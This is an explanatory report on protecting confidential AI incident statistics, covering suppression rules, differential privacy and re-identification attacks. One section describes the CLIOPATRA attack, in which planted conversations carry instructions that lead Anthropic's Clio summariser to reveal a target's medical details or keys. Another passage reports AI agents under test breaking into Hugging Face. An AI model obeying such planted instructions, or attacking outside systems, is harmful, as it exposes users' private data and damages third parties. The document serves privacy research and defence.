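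A regulator can also reveal too much by explaining its rule. If B learns that the total of 70 passed at *p* = 10, it knows that C and D together have at least a tenth of A's figure. The largest whole number A's figure could be is then 40, which is the true figure. The European chapter says keeping *p* and *k* secret is essential. The public therefore can't check whether a table follows these rules, as it can with a minimum count.

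Withholding unsafe totals may not protect a company that is the only contributor to a cell. In an example from Daalmans and de Waal, a row has two hidden cells with one contributor each, and their true values are 100 and 150. An outsider can tell only that each value lies between 0 and 250, but either company can subtract its own figure from 250 to get the other's exactly, so complementary suppression fails.

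With so few contributors, the regulator could ask them for permission. If A consents, the regulator has to protect only the other three, and A becomes the best-placed intruder. A would subtract its own 40 from the total of 70 and estimate B's figure as 30, which is 20 per cent too high, so the total now passes at *p* = 15. European foreign trade statistics protect only companies that ask for it, because the standard rules would blank out too much of such detailed tables. According to the European chapter, there were no serious complaints for a long time. In an incident table, though, the developers with the worst figures would have the most reason to ask for protection.

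### Customers and products inside one developer

In a developer's own table, the contributors may be customers. In the earlier example, one of 20 customers had 390 of the 412 incidents. If the second-largest customer had 4 and the other 18 had one each, the second-largest can subtract its own 4 from the total and estimate 408 for the largest. That estimate is only 4.6 per cent too high, so the total fails at *p* = 10. Since the developer has published the number of customers, the second-largest can also subtract at least one incident for each of the other 18, which leaves at most 390, the largest customer's exact figure.

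This works only if the customer knows its own figure as the developer counts it. It probably knows this if customers file the reports themselves. If the developer's automated monitoring finds the incidents, customers may never hear about some of them.

The developer could merge this cell with another, but whether the merged total passes depends on who is in the second cell. If the second cell adds ten new customers with three incidents each, the smaller customers now have 48 incidents, or 12.3 per cent of the largest customer's 390, and the total passes at *p* = 10. If one new customer accounts for all 30 added incidents, it becomes the second-largest contributor. It can subtract its own incidents from the total and estimate the largest customer's count to within 5.6 per cent, so the total still fails. Neither calculation allows for readers who know the number of customers and can subtract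 one incident for each of the others, so the developer should also avoid publishing that number.

There may also be fewer customers than there appear to be, since five accounts could belong to one hospital group. Under the European chapter, offices should combine the units of one company before applying any rule. A developer can do this only if it knows which accounts belong to the same organization.

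If the contributors are products, they all belong to the developer, which can decide how much to reveal about them. But a product may have one main customer. If a single hospital's installation accounts for 90 per cent of the incidents in "healthcare products", the total is close to that hospital's own record, even if the cell covers six products. The developer therefore has to apply the rules to customers as well.

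### Incidents already in the news

Readers can also subtract public incidents from a total. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). In August, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

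Suppose a regulator publishes that three developers reported 12 incidents of agents attacking outside systems in one quarter. Two unnamed developers had 7 and 4, and OpenAI had one, the Hugging Face break-in. The total meets a minimum group size of three. It also passes the *p*% rule at *p* = 10, because the developer with 4 would subtract its own incidents from the total and estimate 8 for the largest count, 14 per cent too high. But if that developer knows that OpenAI had only one incident, it can subtract that too and get exactly 7.

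In this example, publicity about one company exposes another. A would be exposed in the same way in the four-developer example if newspapers had reported all five incidents at C and D. The European chapter gives an extreme case in which 99 of 100 companies are listed on the stock market and have to publish their figures, so anyone can work out the last company's figures from the total. AI developers have disclosed far less, but *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the security incidents in the news by the end of September 2026 involved OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

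A reader can reliably subtract an incident from a total only if they know the total includes it. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Mission Local) that a state official told a hearing on 10 August the break-in did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. Subtracting it from a total of mandatory reports would therefore give the wrong answer.

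Dates and definitions cause similar uncertainty. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which included activity leading up to the attack. A quarterly table could therefore place the case in either the second or third quarter. About 700 agents took part, so a regulator might count one incident or several. Vague definitions make subtraction harder, but they also make the figures less useful to other readers.

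A safer approach is to list the public incidents by name, remove them from the confidential total, and test what remains. In the example with 12 incidents, the remaining 11 come from only two developers, so the regulator would have to withhold them and publish only the one incident already in the news.

### The former American safe harbour for shared industry data

Competition authorities once had their own rule for totals from a few companies. Rivals that exchange figures on prices or wages can use them to collude. In policy statements on health care that date back to 1993, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that, absent extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge providers for taking part in written surveys of prices or pay that met these conditions:

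- A third party, such as a trade association or government agency, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25 per cent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Recipients could not identify the prices or pay of any particular provider.

For an ordinary sum, the 25 per cent limit protects companies far better than the usual p% rules. The two largest contributors can make up at most half the total, so if the second-largest estimated the largest's figure by subtracting its own from the total, the estimate would be at least 200 per cent too high. If two contributors pooled their figures, their estimate would still be at least 100 per cent too high. The four-developer total would fail because it has too few contributors and A has 57 per cent of the incidents.

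The agencies gradually applied these conditions to other industries, including in a 2014 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023). But the Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing, and said it would judge conduct case by case. The FTC withdrew them too in July.

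A senior Justice Department official had explained the objections in a speech the day before the department's withdrawal. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises the official's argument that five participants may still harm competition if together they hold much of the market, that AI can make older data more valuable to competitors, and that using a third party doesn't remove the danger. These objections concern collusion. They mean that hiding an individual company's figure may not satisfy competition law, but they don't show that five contributors and a 25 per cent limit fail to hide it.

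The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have not replaced the safe harbour. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance, including on information and data sharing, and took comments until 24 April. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

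For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department responds to a company's specific proposal.

Pooling old incident counts is a much milder form of cooperation than delaying a product. The old statements dealt with prices and pay, so they never covered incident counts. An industry body could still use the five-contributor and 25 per cent limits to protect its members' figures, but the agencies no longer promise anything to those who meet them.

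## Adding random noise to incident counts

Minimum counts and limits on each company's share leave the published figures exact, so readers can still subtract one from another. A publisher can instead release every cell and add a small random error to each count. If two noisy tables differ by one, readers can't tell whether a person or the noise caused the difference. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, measures how much protection such noise gives.

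### What epsilon measures

Survey researchers have used randomness since 1965 to ask embarrassing questions. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a version that uses coin flips. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 employees whether they have ever skipped a safety test. Each employee secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the employee flips again and answers yes for heads or no for tails.

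An employee who has skipped a test says yes three-quarters of the time, and one who hasn't says yes a quarter of the time. A single yes doesn't prove that the employee skipped a test, but the developer can still estimate how many did. If 300 of 1,000 employees say yes, about 250 would have done so even if nobody had skipped a test. Skipping a test raises the chance of a yes by 50 percentage points, so the extra 50 yeses suggest that about 100 employees skipped one.

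A yes is three times as likely from an employee who skipped a test. Differential privacy limits this kind of ratio for any release. Take two files, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of epsilon (ε). A smaller epsilon gives more protection. For the coin survey the ratio is 3, so epsilon is about 1.1. The European regulators' draft test also compares a release with and without one person's record, but it doesn't include a number like epsilon.

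Suppose a manager knows about every other report in a table and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain engineer also filed one. If ε = 1, the table can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent. The limit is about 52 per cent at ε = 0.1 and over 99 per cent at ε = 5.

Differential privacy doesn't stop readers from drawing conclusions about groups. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) discuss a smoker whose insurer may raise premiums after a study links smoking to cancer. They don't count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker. For the same reason, noise would not hide the shared cause of the nine internal-use incidents.

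### Noise in the incident table

The usual way to protect a count is the *Laplace mechanism*. The developer first works out the *sensitivity*, Δ, which is the most that one contributor's data can change the published figures. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors exponentially rarer than small ones. The chance of an error larger than *t* in either direction is

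Pr(|error| > *t*) = exp(−*t*ε/Δ)

The error has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding *t* when *t* = ln(20) × Δ/ε, or about 3Δ/ε. With ε = 1 and one report per person, 95 per cent of noisy counts are within about 3 of the true count.

The noise mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy because the probability of publishing a value *y* when the true count is *n* is proportional to exp(−|*y* − *n*|ε/Δ). One contributor can change *n* by at most Δ, which changes the exponent by at most ε and the probability by a factor of at most exp(ε).

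In the table of 140 incidents, each person appears in only one of the nine cells. The developer can add this amount of noise to every cell and still have ε = 1 for the whole table. One possible result, rounded to whole numbers, is:

| | Coding product | Consumer chat | Internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 15 | 31 | 0 | 46 |
| Exceeded permissions | 21 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| Harmful advice | 2 | 58 | −1 | 59 |
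| Total | 38 | 95 | 8 | 141 |

Large counts are still useful after noise is added. A reader who sees 58 cases of harmful advice in consumer chat can be fairly confident that the true number is between 55 and 61. Small counts are less reliable, because a true count of 2 could easily appear as anything from −1 to 5. The true count behind the 0 for data exposure in internal use is 2, and the 6 for exceeded permissions in consumer chat is double the true count.

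The totals are sums of the noisy cells, so publishing them reveals nothing more, but the cells' errors accumulate, and the margin for the grand total is about 8. If the developer instead added noise separately to the true totals, each person would affect four figures (a cell, a row total, a column total and the grand total), and the margin for every figure would be about 12.

Developers also need to add noise to counts of zero. Near and Darais (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the mere appearance of a category can reveal someone's data. If a developer adds a row for "weapons assistance" only after the first such incident, adding noise to that row won't hide that the incident happened. The developer therefore has to list the categories in advance and publish all of them.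 NIST issued the final guidelines in March 2025.

Replacing negative counts with zero removes values that look absurd and protects people just as well, but it biases the figures upwards. At ε = 1, a cell with no incidents would show half an incident on average, so a table with 100 such cells would include about 50 incidents that never happened.

The developer has to hold the true counts to add noise this way, and Near and Darais point out that a leak of the raw data would remove the protection completely. The coin survey avoids this risk because the developer never learns anyone's true answer, but it is far less accurate. With 1,000 employees, its margin is about 54, compared with less than 3 for a single noisy count at the same epsilon.

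### Publishing every quarter

If a developer publishes two tables with independent noise, the probability of seeing both results is the product of the two probabilities. One person's data can change that product by a factor of at most exp(ε₁) × exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂), so the epsilons add. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Publishers often set a limit on this total in advance, called a *privacy budget*.

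Suppression has no equivalent way to add up privacy loss across releases. If the developer had added noise at ε = 1 to the earlier year-to-date counts of 9 and 10, the difference between them would have had a margin of error of about 4, too large to reveal the single incident.

Privacy losses also add up when organisations publish without coordinating, as Ganta and colleagues point out. If a developer and a regulator each publish a noisy table of the same reports at ε = 1, the combined loss is at most 2. If the regulator publishes an exact table instead, the developer's noise doesn't protect the people in that table.

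A quarterly report uses up its privacy budget faster when the same people appear in more of its tables. If every table contains only new reports and nobody files more than once, each person's loss stays at 1 however long the series runs. In year-to-date tables, a report from the first quarter appears four times, for a loss of 4. An employee who files every quarter also has a loss of 4 a year, or 20 over five years. To keep that employee's five-year total at 1, the developer would have to publish each of the 20 tables at ε = 0.05, with a margin of about 60.

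The developer must also draw the noise for each count once and reuse it. If an online dashboard drew new noise each time the page loaded, a visitor could load it 100 times and average the results to get within about 0.3 incidents of the true count.

These limits apply beyond differential privacy. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many accurate answers reveal the data, whatever method a publisher uses. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each filed one report, and a publisher releases only the number of security reports from each pair. The count is one for Ana and Ben, one for Ben and Cara, and two for Ana and Cara. Since Ana and Cara's count is two, both of their reports were about security, which means Ben's was not.

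Dinur and Nissim showed that such an attack can work even if every answer is slightly wrong. In their model, *n* people each have a secret yes or no, and the attacker gets counts of the yeses in random groups. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), about *n* log² *n* counts are enough to recover nearly all the secrets if the errors are of smaller order than √*n*. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) gives a lower number, on the order of *n* log *n*. In simulations for *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018), with 100 records and random noise in every answer, the attack recovered over 95 per cent of the records after 1,150 questions and over 99 per cent after 2,050.

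A quarterly table with nine cells for 140 reports gives far fewer answers than the theorem requires, and each new quarter adds reports as well as figures. The theorem is a greater concern for dashboards that let visitors combine filters for product, region, date and type, because these can produce thousands of overlapping counts of the same reports. Even then, the attacker needs to know who is in each group. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the theorem doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The European paper concludes from the theorem that a fixed amount of noise can be enough if the number of published figures is also fixed.

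### Hiding a report, a person or a customer

Everything so far has assumed one report per person. The *unit of protection* is what the noise hides, which can be one report, one person, one customer or one company. Near and Darais think it often matters more than epsilon. In their example, a customer bought 610 of the 632 spiced lattes that a coffee stand sold in a month. Noise that hides one purchase would still reveal that this customer bought hundreds.

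To protect a larger unit, the developer caps how many incidents each contributor can add and multiplies the noise by the cap. At ε = 1 the margins are:

| Unit of protection | Cap on incidents | 95% margin | Smallest count with a margin of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| One person | 5 | 15 | 150 |
| One customer | 20 | 60 | 600 |

With a margin of 15, only the counts of 58, 31 and 22 in the incident table are clearly above zero. With a margin of 60, no count in the table is clearly above zero, and the total of 140 is uncertain by 43 per cent if the developer publishes only the total.

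A developer that states only "ε = 1" therefore tells readers very little about how well a person or customer is protected. The noisy table above has ε = 1 for a single report, but ε = 5 for a person with five reports and ε = 20 for a customer with 20 incidents. At ε = 20, the limit on the change in probability is a factor of about 485 million, which is effectively no protection.

Caps also cause errors. In the earlier example, one customer had 390 of the 412 incidents across 20 customers. With a cap of 20, the developer would discard 370 of that customer's incidents and publish a figure of about 42, with a margin of 60. Raising the cap to 390 would keep every incident but increase the margin to nearly 1,200.

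At ε = 1, the margin is about three times the largest contribution that a single contributor may make to the total. To hide a customer with 5 per cent of the incidents, a developer needs a margin of 15 per cent of the total. Adding noise is therefore workable for a consumer product with hundreds of thousands of users, but not for a business product with 20 customers. It is also unworkable for a national total from four developers, since hiding developer A, which had 40 of the 70 incidents in the earlier example, would take a margin of about 120 incidents.

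In a medium-sized table, noise can hide the people who report incidents, but it can hide deployments only in very large totals. A developer that has promised its customers confidentiality and has a few hundred incidents will have to drop the breakdown by product or ask its largest customers for permission to publish.

### Noisy minimum counts

A minimum count for publication can itself reveal one person's report. If the minimum is five, a fifth report always turns a blank cell into a published one, so anyone who knew about the first four learns that there was another. Publishers can address this by adding noise to the count before comparing it with the minimum.

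Suppose the threshold is 10 and ε = 1. A cell with 9 contributors has an 18 per cent chance of appearing, and a cell with 10 has a 50 per cent chance. The extra person raises the chance by a factor of *e*, which is what ε = 1 allows. In the incident table, the count of 14 would appear 99 per cent of the time and the count of 3 less than once in 2,000 attempts. The developer can publish the same noisy counts for the cells that pass without any further loss of privacy.

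If the categories are fixed in advance, the threshold adds no formal protection, although it stops readers from treating a noisy count of 2 as a finding. It is needed when the categories come from the data, such as when software sorts conversations into topics that nobody listed beforehand. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for summarising chatbot use in which Google researchers apply this rule.

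This threshold is calculated, unlike the customary five, ten or eleven. A new category with one contributor passes a threshold of *T* with probability ½ exp(−(*T* − 1)ε). At ε = 1, a threshold of 15 keeps that probability below one in a million. Computer scientists call this chance of failure *delta* (δ). If one person could file five reports, the threshold would have to be at least 71 to keep δ below one in a million.

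Chakraborty, Liu and Hasnain (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Cohort Analytics for Personalized Health Platforms*, simulated combining minimum group sizes with noise. Doubling the minimum from 100 to 200 people reduced their measure of severe privacy loss by 20 to 23 per cent. With a minimum of 100, lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 reduced it by 56 per cent, but the share of users whose percentile ranking was wrong by more than 10 points rose from 7 to 32 per cent. These effect sizes depend on assumptions about a health app, so they are a poor guide to the effects on incident tables.

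### Noise compared with the other methods

A developer can also protect a table by merging categories, covering a longer period or giving ranges such as "1–4" and "5–9". In the comparison below, the rare event is a type of severe incident that rises from one case in one quarter to four in the next. The attacker knows about every report except one.

| Method | What readers learn | Rise from one to four | What the attacker learns |
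|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at ε = 1 | Every cell to within about 3 | Uncertain | Odds change by a factor of 2.7 at most |
| Suppression below five | Exact large cells, with 42 or 62% of incidents hidden | Invisible | The last report, if its cell is visible |
| Broader categories | All 140 incidents in four exact cells | Lost in a larger count | The last report, but only its broad type |
| Longer periods | Exact yearly counts, up to a year late | Lost in the yearly total | The last report, but not its quarter |
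| Ranges | The rough size of each cell | Invisible | Nothing, unless the report crosses a boundary |

Adding noise is the only method here that always limits what an attacker who already knows of some reports can learn about the others. Publishing ranges usually does too, but a manager who knows of four reports and sees "5–9" can be certain there was a fifth.

No method preserves the rise well. With noise, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the rise appears as a fall. If the true count had not changed, the two noisy figures would still differ by at least three about 12 per cent of the time. The noisy figures would give readers more evidence of a rise than two blanks would, but not enough to rely on.

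The developer should merge small cells before adding noise, because the noise doesn't shrink with the count. The merged version of the incident table would have cells of 70, 11, 59 and 0, each with a margin of 3, so readers could still see that nearly all the harmful advice came from customer products. Counting over longer periods helps for the same reason. A single yearly count at ε = 1 has a margin of 3, while the sum of four noisy quarterly counts has a margin of nearly 6 and protects people no better.

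### Objections to epsilon and to noisy counts of deaths

Critics object that nobody knows how to choose epsilon (ε). Near and Darais say this is still being researched. They report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many systems use values as high as 20, but experiments have shown that values near 20 don't always protect people. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists Apple features with values from 2 to 16 per user per day. At ε = 2 per day, a person whose phone sent data every day could reach a total ε of 730 in a year, though Apple also applies some de-identification.

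*Lowering the cost of anonymization* argues that organisations should choose a reasonable default for epsilon rather than spend resources searching for a perfect value. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) instead proposes a measure of disclosure risk, which helped data holders choose epsilon in a user study. Minimum counts are just as arbitrary, and with epsilon a developer can at least calculate what an attacker could gain. The developer can also publish epsilon. As Fioretto and colleagues explain, the privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works, whereas a regulator that uses the p% rule has to keep *p* secret.

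Noise is harder to defend for counts of severe incidents. If an AI system contributed to one death, a published figure of 0 or 3 would mislead the public and insult the family. Raising epsilon to 5 would make the rounded count right 92 per cent of the time, but the manager in the earlier example could then become over 99 per cent sure that the engineer had filed a report. Readers can't distinguish one death from none without detecting a single person's data, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

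In practice, a developer can publish exact counts of severe incidents and add noise to the rest. Near and Darais confirm that publishing exact figures doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for noisy figures from the same data. But the noise doesn't protect the exact figures, so the developer has to assess separately whether colleagues, relatives or customers could recognise a case from them.

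## Experiments that tried to recover individuals from protected releases

Before publishing figures about real people, a developer has to judge whether anyone could trace them to individuals. Researchers have tested such judgements by attacking census tables, student records, summaries of AI conversations and interview transcripts. Their success rates depend heavily on what they assumed the attacker already knew and which people they targeted.

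### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from its 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. It protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between places. It set no minimum count for the block tables, so a block with one resident got its own figures. The tables for one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, together show that the resident was a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29.

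In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked or had worked at the Census Bureau, tested whether the same could be done to larger blocks. Using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, they had software search for lists of residents, including each person's sex, age, race and ethnicity, that would produce every published count. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one list fits.

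An early objection was that many different lists would fit most blocks. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that the number of possible reconstructions was practically infinite and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had used only one of them when it claimed to have re-identified 179 million people.

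Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating the largest share of records that could differ between any two lists of records that fit the published tables. If ages are grouped into 38 bands, the share is zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the whole country it is at most 20 per cent. An attacker can do this calculation from public data alone, and so can identify the blocks where only one list fits. Adding two sets of tables about race to the other 32 raised the number of people in those blocks from 83 million to 97 million.

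The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker matches the records to a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and can then read each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record. Abowd and colleagues tried this with commercial files bought around 2010, and with a near-perfect file taken from the census. With the census file, the attack inferred race and ethnicity for 268 million people and was right for 78 per cent of them.

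Critics replied that guessing would do about as well. Most blocks are fairly uniform, so an attacker can assume that everyone belongs to the block's largest group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) called this a "non-attack", because census figures are meant to support such inferences. Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota added that most of the rebuilt records were wrong, so a private investigator who tried the method would soon give up.

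The Bureau's own results partly support both critics. With the commercial files, the attack was right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the majority guess. When age had to match to the year, 47 per cent of the rebuilt records matched a real one. When age only had to fall in the same band, 92 per cent did.

But a majority guess is almost always wrong about people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 3.4 million people who lived in a block with only one possible list, did not belong to the block's largest racial and ethnic group, and shared their sex and age band with no one else there. The table shows how often each method was right about these people when it used the near-perfect file.

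| Method | Everyone | People who differ from their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 78% | 95% |
| Guessing the block's largest group | 77% | 3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 66% | 20% |

The attack gave an answer for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people and was right about 2.3 million, or less than 1 per cent of the population. With the commercial files, it was right about 560,000. These people would have been safe if their own records had not been in the tables, which is the test the EDPB's draft guidelines propose. This failure is hard to see in an average over the whole population.

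An outsider could probably count on somewhat less than 95 per cent. The Bureau used its confidential records to decide who belonged in this group, but an outsider would have to identify its members from rebuilt records, some of which describe households the Bureau had swapped.

Abowd and colleagues then ran the attack on the same data after applying the Bureau's 2020 system, which adds noise under differential privacy. Accuracy for the 3.4 million fell to 22 per cent, about as accurate as guessing each answer in proportion to how common it is. Swapping half of all households instead lowered accuracy only to 78 per cent.

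An incident table gives an attacker much less information than the census tables, which contained about 16 independent figures for every person. The earlier incident table has only one for every 16 reports. The attacker would also need a list of possible reporters with their job, location and other details. A human resources department would have such a list, but a stranger wouldn't.

### Student records that met a minimum of five

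Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, chose a file that had been properly anonymised, because defenders of k-anonymity have long argued that the famous re-identifications involved improperly anonymised data. Harvard and MIT had published the file, which held records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, edX. Professors with expertise in privacy oversaw the work, lawyers reviewed it, and the publishers chose k = 5 after consulting guidance from the US Department of Education.

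The publishers had checked 17 sets of attributes one at a time. One set was the list of courses a student had enrolled in, and each of the other 16 combined gender, birth year, country and activity in a single course. They never checked all the attributes together, although they accepted that each could be public. Cohen did, and found that 7.1 per cent of students were unique and 15.3 per cent were in groups smaller than five.

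The file was not 5-anonymous even on the list of courses, since 245 students had a list that no other student in the file shared. Cohen suspects that the publishers made the file 5-anonymous on courses first and then deleted more records to satisfy the other 16 checks, which left some groups too small. A developer can make the same mistake by removing duplicate or withdrawn incident reports after checking group sizes.

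A student whose record was unique in the file was not always identifiable, because many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank. A record that seemed to fit one person might belong to another who had skipped a question. Allowing for this, Cohen counted 9,125 students, or 1.9 per cent, who were unique beyond doubt.

Cohen also asked who would know enough to find them:

- **An employer** would see the certificates on a job applicant's CV. Of the 16,224 students with a certificate, 732 were unique beyond doubt on what an employer would know, and 333 of those had also failed at least one course.
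- **An acquaintance** might know which courses a student had taken, along with the student's age, gender and country. That was enough to single out 7,108 students.
- **A classmate** could count forum posts. Of the 7,251 students who had posted, 120 had a unique pattern of posts across courses.

Cohen tested the employer's attack by paying about $120 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and searching for 135 students with especially distinctive records. The search produced three matches. Each of these students had signed up for a course and not completed it, and their profiles did not mention this. Cohen was 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches but could not confirm them because the university's ethics board had ruled out contacting the students.

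Three out of 135 is a low yield, mainly because students had no findable profile or had left questions blank. A developer can't rely on either, because incident forms usually have required fields and a colleague doesn't need LinkedIn to recognize someone.

Cohen also proved a more general result. When software makes data k-anonymous by merging categories only when it has to, an attacker who knows this can, for some data, recover a large share of the hidden details by repeated inference, without any outside knowledge about the people in the file. Suppose such a program merges Zurich and London into "Europe", and a file shows five engineers labelled "Europe". They can't all work in the same office, because the program would then have kept that office's name. The group must therefore include someone from each office.

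The proof relies on specially constructed data, and Cohen did not test it on the programs people use, most of which don't promise to merge as little as possible. A developer can defend against the attack simply by choosing broad categories before looking at the reports, because readers then can't learn anything from the merging.

### Planting conversations to expose one user

An attacker can add data to a system that summarises user conversations, whereas the attackers described so far only read what someone else published. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, the system Anthropic uses to sort conversations into groups, discard the small groups and publish a short AI-written description of each remaining one.

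The attack exploits the minimum group size meant to protect the target. Suppose the system discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker writes 49 that closely resemble what the target probably asked. The system then publishes a description only if the target's conversation joins the group and brings it to 50. The planted conversations also contain instructions intended to make the language model include the target's private details in the description.

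For ethical reasons, the researchers used invented people as targets. They wrote 100 medical conversations and inserted them, one at a time, into a set of 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. Guessing from that information alone gave the right disease for 22 of the 100 targets.

When the attacker answered only if a published description named a disease, nearly every answer was right. How often the attacker could answer depended on which language models ran the system. The attacker could name a disease for 65 targets with Qwen models, but for only 17 with Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions.

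The success rate also fell as the number of conversations grew, because the target's conversation was more likely to end up in another group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. The last figure represents two of 100 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. The experiments did not include samples as large as the 250,000 conversations that Anthropic drew for each outside group in 2026.

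A smaller test with Claude models targeted secret keys to software accounts rather than medical details. The attacker knew a company's name and what kind of app it was building, and recovered its key from 56 of 100 invented coding conversations. Those conversations included an instruction for the AI model to copy the key exactly, which made it easier to recover, but people do paste such keys into coding tools.

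Annamalai and colleagues then tested two defences. One was Clio's own check, in which a language model reviews each description for private information before release. They gave it 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. It gave more than half of them the best privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were common facts. K-anonymity was invented because common facts like these can identify a person when combined.

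The other defence was URANIA, the Google researchers' system with noisy minimum counts. One of the attack's three authors also works at Google Research. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. At ε = 25, accuracy fell to 15 to 51 per cent, because the noise sometimes added a disease that nobody in the group had mentioned.

Even an epsilon of 25 gives effectively no formal guarantee. The noise stopped this attack more often than the guarantee required, but a better attack might succeed. A smaller epsilon would give a real guarantee, but URANIA already misses many topics at weak privacy settings. Its guarantee also covers only a single conversation, not everything a person has written.

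Planting false reports could work much better against a small reporting channel. Suppose a developer accepts anonymous reports and publishes each team's count of concerns once it reaches five. A manager who suspects that someone has complained can file four invented reports. If the published count is then five, there was one real complaint. Requiring reports from five different verified employees would make this harder, as would adding random noise to the minimum.

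### The Imperial College audit and the dispute over planting

Before releasing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to test the descriptions it planned to publish. It gave them a document defining which harms counted and what the attacker could do. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

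According to Anthropic, the Imperial team could not re-identify any user or find any breach of the standards in that document. The team linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link identified a tool that many unrelated people use and not a person or company. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, change how the descriptions are written and use the team's method to test future releases itself.

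The result is reassuring about these particular releases. But Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every description and redacted some, so the audit did not test how well the automated system works alone. The samples also contained no data from business customers, so it did not test how well the system hides a company's identity. The result depends on the definition of a breach too. Anthropic counts working out a suppressed number by elimination as a harm only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

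The audit also assumed that the attacker only reads what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic had considered whether an attacker could plant conversations, and judged this possible but the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the sample would be taken or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be drawn in a random sample, form a large enough group and get past automated and human review.

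Annamalai and colleagues, who had reported the attack to Anthropic, answer that an outside researcher or a researcher's acquaintance could know the dates and questions in advance. They also think Anthropic relies too much on the difficulty of planting huge numbers of conversations, because malicious users reportedly do this already. They consider an audit most useful when it assumes an attacker stronger than those who seem likely today.

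Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker who wants about 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant nearly 20,000. If the target had only one relevant conversation, it would still have a one in 400 chance of selection however many the attacker planted, so an attack on that chosen person would nearly always fail.

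An attacker is more likely to succeed if any of thousands of possible victims would be acceptable, or if the target discusses the same illness every day. Success is also more likely if a study covers a narrow subject and samples a large share of the conversations about it. Annamalai and colleagues attacked one target at a time and do not know whether several sets of planted conversations would interfere with one another.

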